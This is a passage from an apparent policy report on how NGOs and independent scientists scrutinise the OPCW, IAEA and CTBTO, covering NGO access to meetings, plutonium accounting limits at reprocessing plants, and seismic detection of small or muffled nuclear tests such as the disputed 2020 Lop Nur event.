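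The groups on the 2025 list also vary in kind, from King's College London and the Pugwash Conferences to the National Old Folks of Liberia. Many represent victims of the chemical attacks on Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. The list includes the German chemical industry's association, although the OPCW may inspect its members' plants. It also includes a Nepal-Pakistan youth council whose entry describes it as an initiative of Pakistan's embassy in Kathmandu, which makes its non-governmental status questionable.

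Relatively few of the 132 look equipped to question an inspection report. The Harvard Sussex Program, which has followed chemical and biological weapons policy for decades, has five core staff. Jean Pascal Zanders, who chaired the OPCW's advisory board on education and outreach until 2019, runs The Trench, a research organization in France. Attendance figures therefore overstate how much expert scrutiny the OPCW receives.

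### Is the OPCW unusual?

The CWC Coalition complains that the OPCW's procedure differs from that of other meetings on weapons of mass destruction. Part of the difference may be what happens when governments don't reach a decision. Two rules from outside arms control show an alternative. One, from the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC 1996), covers UN conferences in general. The other, published by the UN's office on drugs and crime (UNODC), covers the conference of the treaty against organised crime.

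| Meeting | Who considers applications | If governments take no decision |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Conference | General Committee, then the full Conference | The NGO has no approval and can't attend |
| UN conferences under the 1996 rules | The preparatory committee, on the secretariat's recommendation | After 24 hours the NGO gets interim accreditation |
| Organised-crime conference | The conference's bureau | NGOs with UN consultative status should get in, and others should if nobody objects |

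The 1996 rules also let an NGO accredited to one preparatory session attend the later ones and the conference without being vetted again. Governments can still exclude a group under either rule, but both make it harder to do so through delay. Under the organised-crime rule, an NGO that already has UN status can be excluded only if the Conference decides against it. The OPCW could adopt either idea without giving NGOs a role in negotiations, which the 1996 rules expressly deny them.

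An NGO can speak at a treaty meeting without scrutinizing the verification body. States that support the nuclear test-ban treaty hold periodic meetings, called Article XIV conferences, to bring it into force. In September 2025 a representative of the Arms Control Association delivered a joint civil society statement at one of them. *NGO Statement for the 14th meeting of the CTBTO Article XIV Conference* (2025) concentrates on the nine states whose ratification is still needed. It asks governments to give the CTBTO, the treaty's verification body, enough money and technical support, and praises its monitoring network as far more effective than its designers envisioned.

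In one request, the statement goes further and urges governments to develop technical methods for detecting very small explosions at former test sites, with help from independent scientists, the CTBTO or both. That would give outsiders some role in verification, but the aim is to watch states more closely, and the request doesn't criticize the CTBTO's work. The endorsers included Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, and several academic physicists, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the absence of criticism.

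### "Symbolic rather than substantive"

Alexander Ghionis, a research fellow at the Harvard Sussex Program, presented a paper on NGOs and the OPCW at a side event in November 2023. Brenes Castro and Schieb quote him as calling NGOs' participation in the Conference "symbolic rather than substantive". He reasoned that by the time NGOs speak, governments have finished most of the negotiations that NGOs' views might have influenced.

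The session of November 2025 largely bears him out. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), the Executive Council had sent the Conference a draft budget on 9 October, and the Conference adopted the budget on its second day. The Council had recommended a new Director-General on 10 October, and the Conference appointed her by acclamation. The most contested decision was on restoring Syria's rights in the organisation, which the Conference had suspended in 2021. By 26 November the draft had 44 co-sponsors. Brazil proposed amendments, withdrew them, and then dissociated itself from the decision. An NGO with a few minutes at the podium had little hope of changing a text that a government the size of Brazil's couldn't change at that stage.

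Eleven of the 132 NGOs gave presentations, averaging five or six minutes each if they kept to their hour. The report lists their names in one paragraph but doesn't summarise what any of them said, although it does record which governments dissociated themselves from decisions.

Three speeches from 2025 covered reasonable subjects, but governments could act on all of them without anyone examining how the inspectors work. *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025), by VERTIC staff and a colleague from Ghana, addressed the laws that each state has to pass. *Education and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Foy and Lisa, 2025) discussed teaching. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) called for measures against threats from AI.

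Walker's 2024 statement came closer to acting as a watchdog. He complained that senior OPCW officials rarely accept invitations to speak in public. He also asked for the release of every state's original declaration of its chemical weapons, because all declared stockpiles are now gone. Researchers could then compare what states first told the OPCW with what historians and inspectors later found. Yet he described NGOs and the OPCW's public affairs office as "rowing in the same direction", and thanked the foreign ministries of Canada, Germany and Norway for supporting his coalition. The coalition has reasons to be polite, since it chooses the speakers, depends on sympathetic governments and wants better access at future meetings.

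NGOs had some success in changing the accreditation timetable. They protested about accreditation in November 2022 and May 2023, sympathetic governments took up the complaint, and by 2025 applicants had fixed dates. The sequence suggests that the protests helped, although governments also had their own reasons to want less paperwork. But the change concerned only NGOs' access to meetings. Even Brenes Castro and Schieb, who argue for involving civil society, give no example of an NGO statement that changed a decision about inspections.

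Ghionis's verdict fits the side events less well. The Royal United Services Institute in London presented its research on North Korea's chemical weapons capability at three OPCW meetings and reports that all three events were well attended. The Stimson Center in Washington showed delegates prototype software meant to help states carry out Article III of the convention, under which they declare their chemical weapons and related facilities. Canada's government paid for the project. Delegates can question the researchers at such events, and researchers with a tested method can show them more than a five-minute speech can convey.

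## How do NGOs and academics test a verification body's methods?

Few of the NGOs that attend treaty meetings test inspectors' methods. Those that do rely on published documents, interviews and their own calculations, and one study can take years. VERTIC, whose staff spoke at the OPCW's 2025 session, does such research, but it also works for the governments that belong to the verification bodies.

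### VERTIC

VERTIC (the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre) opened in London in 1986, seven years before governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is a charity with a small staff, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Verification Research, Training and Information Centre*. One programme studies monitoring and inspection, including IAEA safeguards. In another, lawyers advise governments on the national laws that the chemical and biological weapons treaties require.

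In 2002 Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC for seven years, chaired an independent commission on whether inspectors could verify the nuclear test ban. He also edited five editions of the *Verification Yearbook* and the newsletter *Trust & Verify*. VERTIC has worked with governments, for example as an observer when Britain and Norway practised checking the dismantling of a warhead.

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) illustrates its usual approach. It reports on workshops in Vienna and Pretoria attended by 33 researchers, diplomats and policymakers, half of them from governments. They discussed whether the UN should set up a group of scientists to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. Their model was a group, mostly seismologists, that worked on a monitoring system for a nuclear test ban from 1976 to 1996, with little prospect of a treaty for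 much of that time.

Work like this can improve a verification system before it exists. But it also means that VERTIC helps design methods, advises the states subject to them, and comments on how they perform. UIA's directory entry, *Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC)*, lists it as affiliated with the IAEA. American scientists who published with campaigning groups, rather than VERTIC, made the bluntest technical criticism of the agency.

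### How much plutonium could go missing?

Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a reactor, but not the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract it. At such a "bulk-handling" plant, the operator measures what goes in, what comes out and what remains inside, and inspectors check the measurements. The difference between the amount of plutonium that should be there and the amount the operator finds is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because no measurement is exact, so inspectors have to decide whether a shortfall is an error or a theft.

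The IAEA's standard is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material needed to make one bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The agency aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within a month.

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked whether the IAEA could meet this goal at large plants. The Nuclear Control Institute, an NGO in Washington, published his paper. Fifteen years later a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists checked whether his argument still held (Lyman, 2005, in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

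An illustrative plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, has a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent and balances its books annually. The standard error of that balance is 80 kg, ten times a significant quantity. Inspectors must choose how large a shortfall should set off an alarm. The IAEA's advisers had settled on a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg.

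A thief who took exactly 132 kg would still have an even chance of escaping notice, since measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to catch the theft 95 per cent of the time, the true loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors. The two margins together give the formula that the IAEA used:

E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here E is the smallest loss that accounting can be expected to detect, σ is the relative measurement uncertainty, and A is the amount of plutonium handled between inventories. For the illustrative plant, E is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

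Miller estimated 246 kg for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho. James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguarding reprocessing plants, wrote in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990) that the agency judged the operator's books at a plant of about this size against an "accountancy verification goal" of 250 kg. The critics and the agency broadly agreed on what annual accounting could do but disagreed about how much that mattered.

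Lovett was in some ways harsher than Miller. He thought ordinary accounting could already detect much smaller losses, of about 75 kg. But by his account, the agency decided in the mid-1980s not to tighten its goal because doing so would penalise operators who had adopted good measurement methods. He also said that inspectors wrote their own criteria each year for an effective inspection, based on what they could achieve with the money available, and lowered them when funding fell. The agency still called safeguards effective in its annual report, and the Board saw little reason to increase the budget.

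### Is 8 kilograms the right threshold?

In August 1994, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, challenged a measure the IAEA uses, the "significant quantity" of nuclear material. They asked Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, to cut it from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and from 25 kg to 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

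Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, traced the IAEA's 8 kg plutonium threshold to a 1967 UN document. They pointed out that the Nagasaki bomb contained only 6.1 kg of plutonium, and estimated that a skilled designer could make a smaller but still devastating weapon with about 1 kg. The IAEA acknowledged that advanced nuclear states could use less than its threshold, but treated this as a special case. Cochran and Paine replied that the relevant knowledge was decades old and partly public. They also thought a threshold should be well below the amount needed for one bomb, because a state could take a little from each of several plants.

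They illustrated the change with a small fuel factory. Every year about 15 kg of its plutonium sticks inside sealed equipment, where the operator can measure it only to within 10 per cent. After five years 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to the IAEA's threshold. With a threshold of 1 kg, inspectors would have to ask for a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, accepted part of the argument and wanted the figure lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, disagreed strongly and said it wasn't clear that terrorists could manage with less material. Outsiders could check only some of the calculation, because Cochran had relied partly on anonymous weapons experts.

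The IAEA gave two somewhat inconsistent answers. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, adding that they preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year to inspect nuclear facilities, and he thought stricter thresholds could easily double that.

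Three weeks later the head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud, replied to NRDC that repeated reviews had found too little reason to change the values once reviewers considered cost as well as mass and weapons technology. If both men were right, the significant quantity depends partly on budget, although the IAEA defines it in purely technical terms.

Pellaud also objected to the idea that thefts below a certain size are invisible. He wrote that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size. This is true, but at the illustrative plant a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing was missing.

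### Cameras, tanks and weekly accounts

The IAEA's better defence is that inspectors don't rely on the annual balance alone. They also use cameras and seals, so a thief would have to get past these as well as keep the amount stolen within the measurement error. Cochran and Paine call such measures an important supplement but doubt they would catch a careful diversion by the plant's operators.

*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how extra information helped inspectors at a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany. They copied readings from the chart recorders on 25 tanks and used them to settle discrepancies. The recorders belonged to the operator and nobody had authenticated them, but faking all the charts consistently would have taken great effort.

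The IAEA also found that the operator of the same plant was filtering samples before analysis, which left out any plutonium in undissolved particles. The 1 per cent figure may not include this kind of error. It always shifts the result in the same direction, so taking more samples doesn't cancel it out.

The other remedy is to balance the books more often. The less plutonium passes through between inventories, the smaller the absolute error. Applied to the illustrative plant, the formula gives these results:

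| Time between balances | Measurement uncertainty | Standard error | Loss detectable 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One year | 0.3% | 24 kg | 79 kg |
| One month | 1% | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 1% | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

Miller found that weekly inventories, shown in the last row, could reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity. But Lyman points out that emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Operators would therefore have to estimate the plutonium inside a running plant, which adds an error that is not included in the table. Lovett's article cites a less favourable estimate of 18 kg for a one-week balance and 24 kg over a year.

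Lovett still considered this "near-real-time" accounting the approach to pursue, because statisticians can look for a change in the trend across a long series of balances. He thought that combining it with better measurements should make the 8 kg goal achievable, and that the remaining obstacles were mostly political.

An accident at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant was a rough test of near-real-time accounting. In 2001, officials from the plant's operator and from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, described the method as "fully operational" there. A broken pipe later leaked liquid containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and according to Lyman, nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. The plant's accountants spotted it before the safety instruments did, but the operator said in its review that their system was never meant to track material in near real time.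 The plutonium never left the building, and Euratom rather than the IAEA was responsible for safeguards. Still, the loss should have been easier to detect than a theft, because nobody was trying to conceal it.

### What changed after the criticism?

The IAEA didn't adopt NRDC's proposal. Lyman found the 8 kg figure still in use in 2005, and as late as 2001 the agency expected an uncertainty of 1 per cent at reprocessing plants. It had dropped the 250 kg goal from its criteria when it revised them in 1991. Some people took this as a sign of higher standards, but Lyman suspected that the agency was hiding an embarrassing number. Heinonen later made a similar complaint about results missing from the Safeguards Implementation Report, though neither claim proves that concealment was the motive.

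Meanwhile the agency had turned its attention to secret facilities. In his letter, Pellaud mentioned plans for detecting undeclared activities, which were due to go to the Board in March 1995. This was a sensible priority after Iraq, since a state with a hidden plant has no need to steal from a declared one. But it also led to looser accounting in some places. Inspectors may take longer to meet the detection goals where a state has accepted wider inspections and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared work.

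Outside pressure had its clearest effect at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. Plutonium had been building up in the plant's equipment since it opened in 1988, much as in Cochran and Paine's example. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the residue only to within about 15 per cent, so inspectors couldn't rule out that at least 8 kg had left the plant. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the plutonium directly. The operator refused, and the dispute remained private until the Nuclear Control Institute disclosed it in 1994.

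The operator then agreed to close the plant and recover the material. It spent $100 million to remove and replace equipment, and in November 1996 announced that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for. Lyman, the source of this account, had worked for the institute and may give it too much credit, but the order of events supports him. In this case the outsiders helped by publicizing a demand that the inspectors had already made in private but couldn't enforce.

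In a 2014 press release, *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material*, the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, a research group at the University of Texas, said the IAEA still couldn't reliably detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. Sokolski took up the subject again in *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards* (2025), after the attacks on Iran. He suggested judging what the agency might learn by asking what inspectors could do if they regained the access they had before the bombing.

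Ehinger and Johnson expected safeguards at the Rokkasho plant to succeed, given thirty years of lessons from other plants. But four years earlier, Lyman had noted that none of the reports he had seen on Rokkasho claimed that inspectors could meet the detection goals.

### Studying the whole organisation

Researchers have to talk to the people involved to learn whether a secretariat uses its legal powers and whether its governing body works, because measurement errors don't show either. After leaving VERTIC, Findlay spent two and a half years on what he called the first independent academic study of the IAEA, published as *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay, 2012).

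He interviewed current and former diplomats, IAEA officials, national regulators and academics, most of them anonymously. He presented early findings at Harvard and in Washington, and two official reviewers commented on the work. David Waller, a former Deputy Director General of the IAEA, commented on the draft chapters on management and finance. Few outsiders get this much access, but readers can't check what the anonymous officials told him, and Waller, as a former senior manager, may have had his own view of how those chapters should read.

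Findlay's verdict was mostly favourable. He called the agency irreplaceable, good value for money, and "mostly" effective and efficient. But he found that it hadn't used all its existing powers. Disputes between developed and developing countries, especially over compliance, had damaged the cooperative habits of its governing bodies. Its technical aid programme for poorer members suffered from weak management and too little money, and some states took advantage of it.

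These conclusions are less dramatic than the claim that 33 bombs' worth of plutonium could disappear, and they would be harder to reach from a university office. The study also discusses the "culture" of the safeguards department, which Findlay wrote about again in a 2022 book.

He recommended more money for the IAEA, which was already asking for it. American government auditors and a commission of eminent persons had also examined the agency and proposed reforms before him, so it is difficult to credit any later change to his report, even where the agency did what he advised. The shutdown at Tokaimura is easier to trace to the institute's disclosure, because the disclosure concerned one plant and one refusal.

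### Are the critics independent?

NRDC apparently took no government money for its nuclear work, since the funders it listed were five private foundations, including the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation. Its motives were still questioned. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American arm of a British reprocessing company, told the *New York Times* that the group's "hidden agenda" was to close down the reprocessing industry.

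Cochran was fairly open about the agenda, telling the same newspaper that the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce. Meigs, who also had an obvious interest, said that measuring smaller quantities would be so expensive that nobody would do it.

The best reason to trust the critics' arithmetic is that Lovett, who wanted reprocessing to continue under better safeguards, reported an official figure within a few kilograms of Miller's. Lovett had worked at the agency, which is how he knew about the 250 kg goal and the decision not to change it. NRDC's estimate of bomb quantities also drew on people who had worked on weapons. Excluding everyone with official connections would have excluded much of the knowledge behind both criticisms.

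Organisations that work with governments may also take money from them, which can influence the projects they propose. VERTIC receives money from foundations, governments and other bodies. The Norwegian foreign ministry supported the research for VERTIC's 2017 paper. VERTIC disclosed this in print and said it had itself reviewed the terms and found them compatible with its charitable purposes. Disclosure lets readers take the source of the money into account, but it doesn't show which projects an NGO never proposed because potential government funders would have disliked them.

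Former officials also help to run VERTIC. In 2017 its board included Laura Rockwood, the former IAEA lawyer, and Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary. Richard Butler, who once led the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq, was on its list of consultants. Such people know what inspectors can realistically ask for and which documents matter. They may also tend to see problems as the secretariat does, and they would rather not embarrass former colleagues.

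The specialists who do this work form a small circle. Findlay spent 13 years as an Australian diplomat before he ran VERTIC. Ontario's government supported the Canadian institute that published his IAEA study, and Harvard gave him a fellowship to finish it. The people he thanks include Heinonen, Hibbs, Rauf, Sokolski and Andreas Persbo, a later head of VERTIC. These specialists have been reading and advising each other for years, so agreement among several of them shouldn't count as several independent judgments.

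How much the ties matter depends on the kind of claim. Readers can repeat Miller's calculation and dispute his 1 per cent figure, whoever paid for the work. Findlay's judgement that the agency was mostly effective rests on conversations that nobody else heard, so readers have more reason to ask who he was and who supported him.

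## Can outside scientists repeat the work of the nuclear test monitors?

Nuclear test detection is the easiest kind of verification to check from outside. Anyone can redo Miller's calculation for a reprocessing plant, but the measurements behind it come from inside the plant. An underground nuclear explosion, by contrast, can shake the ground thousands of kilometres away, where the government responsible cannot control who measures it. Universities run their own seismometers to study earthquakes, and many share the recordings openly.

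Seismologists have long monitored nuclear tests on their own. Discover Magazine's *Seismic Shift* describes how one, named Wallace, read in a newspaper that a Chinese test was coming and connected his office terminal to seismometers in Kyrgyzstan. When China set off a bomb in July 1996, a newsletter from IRIS, an American university consortium, called it at least the 44th Chinese test, based on a list kept by the seismologist Paul Richards. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, puts the total at 45.

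Outside scientists were correcting official claims about test detection decades before the CTBTO existed. In September 1957, the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton nuclear explosion under Nevada, code-named Rainier. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismometers had detected it no more than 400 km away, which implied that monitoring a test ban would require a very dense network. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), scientists protested and the estimate was raised to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. The new figure was also uncertain, since the Alaskan instrument had picked up many signals of similar size that day.

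### From a tremor to a yield

A seismometer records constantly, and most of what it records is noise. Software usually flags a signal when the average shaking over a short period rises well above the average over a longer one. Groups of sensors, called arrays, can detect weaker signals than single instruments can. In theory, 16 sensors can detect signals four times weaker than one can (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Analysts can also compare a new recording with one from an earlier event at almost the same spot. This method, waveform cross-correlation, lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten.

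Analysts locate the event by timing its seismic waves. P waves, which compress the rock, travel faster than S waves, which shear it sideways, so the gap between their arrivals gives the distance from the station. An array can also estimate the direction from the order in which the wave reaches its sensors. With several stations, analysts look for the place and time that best fit all the arrivals. A location based on one station is much less certain.

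The same waves help to separate explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong P waves, while an earthquake moves rock along a fault and usually produces stronger S waves. Analysts compare the ratio of P to S waves with the ratios from known events nearby. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, did this for a magnitude 4.8 event close to China's test site and found that it looked more like past earthquakes than past tests. The method is less reliable for tiny events. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), a study of small tremors at North Korea's test site, could not measure the ratio reliably when the signals were close to the noise. Even when the waves clearly come from an explosion, analysts can't tell from them whether it was nuclear or chemical.

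Yield comes last. In 1992 Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine published a formula for the Soviet test site at Shagan River in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. For a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀(Y) is (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75, or about −2.27. That makes Y about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tons.

The formula is based on much larger explosions in one kind of rock, so its estimate for one this small is a rough guess. If magnitude rose by a full unit for each tenfold increase in yield, rather than by 0.75, the same tremor would imply a yield of 20 tons.

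A government can also muffle the blast by setting it off in a large cavity, where the gas has room to expand and pushes less sharply on the walls. Specialists call this decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that found a reduction in apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt, the largest on record, and expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock. Applied to a magnitude of 2.75, these factors give:

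| Formula used | Not muffled | Muffled in hard rock | Muffled in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shagan River, slope 0.75 | 5.4 tons | 110–220 tons | 380 tons |
| Same formula with slope 1 | 20 tons | 400–800 tons | 1,400 tons |

Hiding a nuclear test in a cavity is difficult because the tester must dig the cavity and keep it sealed. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and warns that vaporised material may escape through cracks in hard rock. Thick salt seals better than hard rock. Long tunnels are easier to dig but muffle less, by a factor of around 5 to 10 in chemical explosions.

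### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration argued that nobody could adequately verify a complete test ban, and Soviet governments had long resisted foreign monitoring on their territory. In May 1986 the environmental group NRDC made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main test site. That July, American university seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 km from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, and two more stations followed.

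The Soviet Union had suspended testing in 1985, so at first there were no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it had the American instruments switched off during tests, which no real treaty could have allowed. The stations still recorded earthquakes and, in September 1987, chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons arranged by the two sides. The ground was quiet and the rock carried weak signals well, so stations inside the country could probably detect much smaller tests than distant stations could.

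The scientists had no verification body to check yet. They were testing the American claim that a ban could not be verified and the Soviet claim that foreign instruments were unacceptable, and they weakened both claims. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in a joint experiment.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismometers picked up a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its test site. American officials had already noticed activity at the site and suspected a nuclear test. Newspapers reported the suspicion within two weeks.

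Richards and his colleague Won-Young Kim at Columbia University compared a recording of the 1997 event, made in northern Finland, with one of a Soviet nuclear test in 1990. The S waves in 1997 were much stronger relative to the P waves, as expected from an earthquake. Their article in *Nature* that October, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. A smaller tremor followed a few hours later, which also suggested an earthquake.

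In early November the CIA, after consulting outside experts, announced that the event was not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the site, but it would not say for certain that the event was an earthquake. The academics had been checking the US government rather than the CTBTO's future monitoring system, which was still being tested. Their case was strong because it relied on the event's location as well as wave types, and a secret test under the open sea was implausible.

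### Radioactive gas and silent seismometers

Seismologists have also challenged another outsider, Lars-Erik De Geer of Sweden's defence research agency. He studied traces of radioactive xenon found in South Korea and Japan in the spring of 2010, along with barium-140 from Okinawa. Some of the measurements came from CTBTO stations. Both substances come from nuclear fission and decay at known rates, so their proportions can help to date it. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012), he argued that North Korea had carried out two unannounced tests of 50 to 200 tons, in April and May.

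Schaff, Kim and Richards replied the same year with a search of recordings from Mudanjiang in north-eastern China. They used signals from North Korea's known tests as templates and examined five days that fitted De Geer's account. They found nothing, and concluded that any unmuffled explosion near the test site above about one ton would have shown up. Muffling doesn't easily explain the lack of a signal, because even if it made explosions of 50 to 200 tons look 20 to 40 times smaller, they would still look like explosions of 1.25 to 10 tons.

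De Geer later narrowed his claim to one test in May. In 2015 Zhang and Wen reported seismic evidence for a test of about three tons on 12 May, which seemed to support him. But in 2017 Kim, Richards and colleagues compared the wave types and found that the event looked more like an earthquake. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that there was a test, but it doesn't explain where the barium came from. Outsiders in this dispute were mainly checking each other, although De Geer had first accused North Korea of tests that no government or monitoring body had reported.

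### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it to avoid detection. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States wanted a pretext to resume its own testing.

The CTBTO's head answered the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the CTBTO's network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He added that the network could detect tests of about 500 tons or more.

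Outside experts also found no seismic evidence of the nuclear test that China allegedly conducted at Lop Nur in 2020. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, saw no sign of an explosion near the test site in public seismic data, Michigan Public (2026) reported. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports no event at the site in the earthquake databases that CSIS analysts searched. Satellite images neither supported nor disproved the allegation.

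On 17 February, a second American official, assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw, released the details. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that he described a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

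In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 9:18 UTC. They were far below the 500-ton level, and their cause could not be assessed with confidence from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, because the first had denied only that there was a recognisable nuclear test. But readers of the first could easily have assumed that the network had recorded nothing, and the CTBTO gave the fuller account only after the media asked more questions.

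NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found the signal once it knew the time. Its head of verification, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the wave ratios fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station. An earthquake could produce the same pattern. He estimated a yield of tens of tons if the blast was not muffled, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if it was. Liang quotes NORSAR's conclusion that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". The tremor was also much smaller than those from the ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, for which Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5.

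*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, takes the American case further. It reports a US estimate of 10 tons, multiplies it by 20 to 40 to account for muffling, and argues that the resulting 200 to 400 tons is too much for the experiments the treaty permits. This is close to circular, because the larger figure already assumes that China muffled the blast. The paper also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing. Yet the coordinates in Floyd's statement put the two events almost 60 km apart. Locations based on such weak signals may be off by that much, so a collapse remains possible, but the published positions don't support it.

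Independent scientists were checking an American accusation about China's conduct. They could say that the evidence was weaker than Yeaw claimed, but they couldn't clear China. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether Washington had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The treaty provides for inspections that might settle such a case, but only once it is in force.

Better measurements of muffled explosions would help outside scientists repeat the monitors' work. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes the experiment as imitating a muffled nuclear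 test. Outside scientists would gain most if the agency published its recordings with the sizes of the charge and the tunnel.

### Which CTBTO data can outsiders get?

Lewis and CSIS searched public sources, while NORSAR also receives CTBTO data because it runs Norway's national data centre for the treaty. A university researcher without such a role needs a confidentiality contract with the CTBTO, which can cover recordings from the network's seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radionuclide stations, and the CTBTO data centre's lists of events. Some countries also release recordings from their own stations in the network, so anyone can download part of the same data without asking the CTBTO.

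Kitov's study of June 2020 shows some of what an outsider can do with CTBTO recordings. News reports had given him a date but no time, so he reprocessed three days of data for a wide area around Lop Nur, using 76 earlier events as templates. His software found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, whereas the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one. He thought most came from mining and other industry, and he identified none as a test. An analyst would still have to confirm the detections.

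This was a check on the monitoring body. Kitov writes that in earlier experiments, analysts who reviewed such results found 50 to 70 per cent more events than the official bulletin contained, and the additional events met the CTBTO's own criteria. He estimates that the bulletin for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4. By the Shagan River formula, that corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of roughly 250 tons, which is consistent with Floyd's more cautious figure of 500 tons. Kitov has links to the organisation, though, having published with Lassina Zerbo, one of its former heads.

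The CTBTO also uses its data to correct outsiders. VCDNP's *Strengthening Monitoring and Verification in Support of the Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) recounts how social media users speculated about two tremors in northern Iran. The CTBTO's recordings showed that the tremors resembled earlier earthquakes in the area. People without access to those recordings could still check this finding against public seismometer data.

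Even published research may carry personal risks. In July 2026 the Croatian newspaper *Jutarnji list* reported that China had accused an American seismologist, Youlin Chen, of spying. Novak (2026), in *Američkom seizmologu prijeti smrtna kazna u Kini*, wrote that the case centred on a paper about mysterious tests and that Chen could face life in prison or the death penalty.

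## What can satellite-image analysts establish when inspectors are shut out?

When inspectors can't enter a tunnel that holds uranium, outsiders have to rely mainly on satellite images, which show the ground above the tunnel and the vehicles at its entrance. University instruments abroad can't detect the uranium, whereas seismologists can check claims about nuclear tests because the waves from an explosion cross borders.

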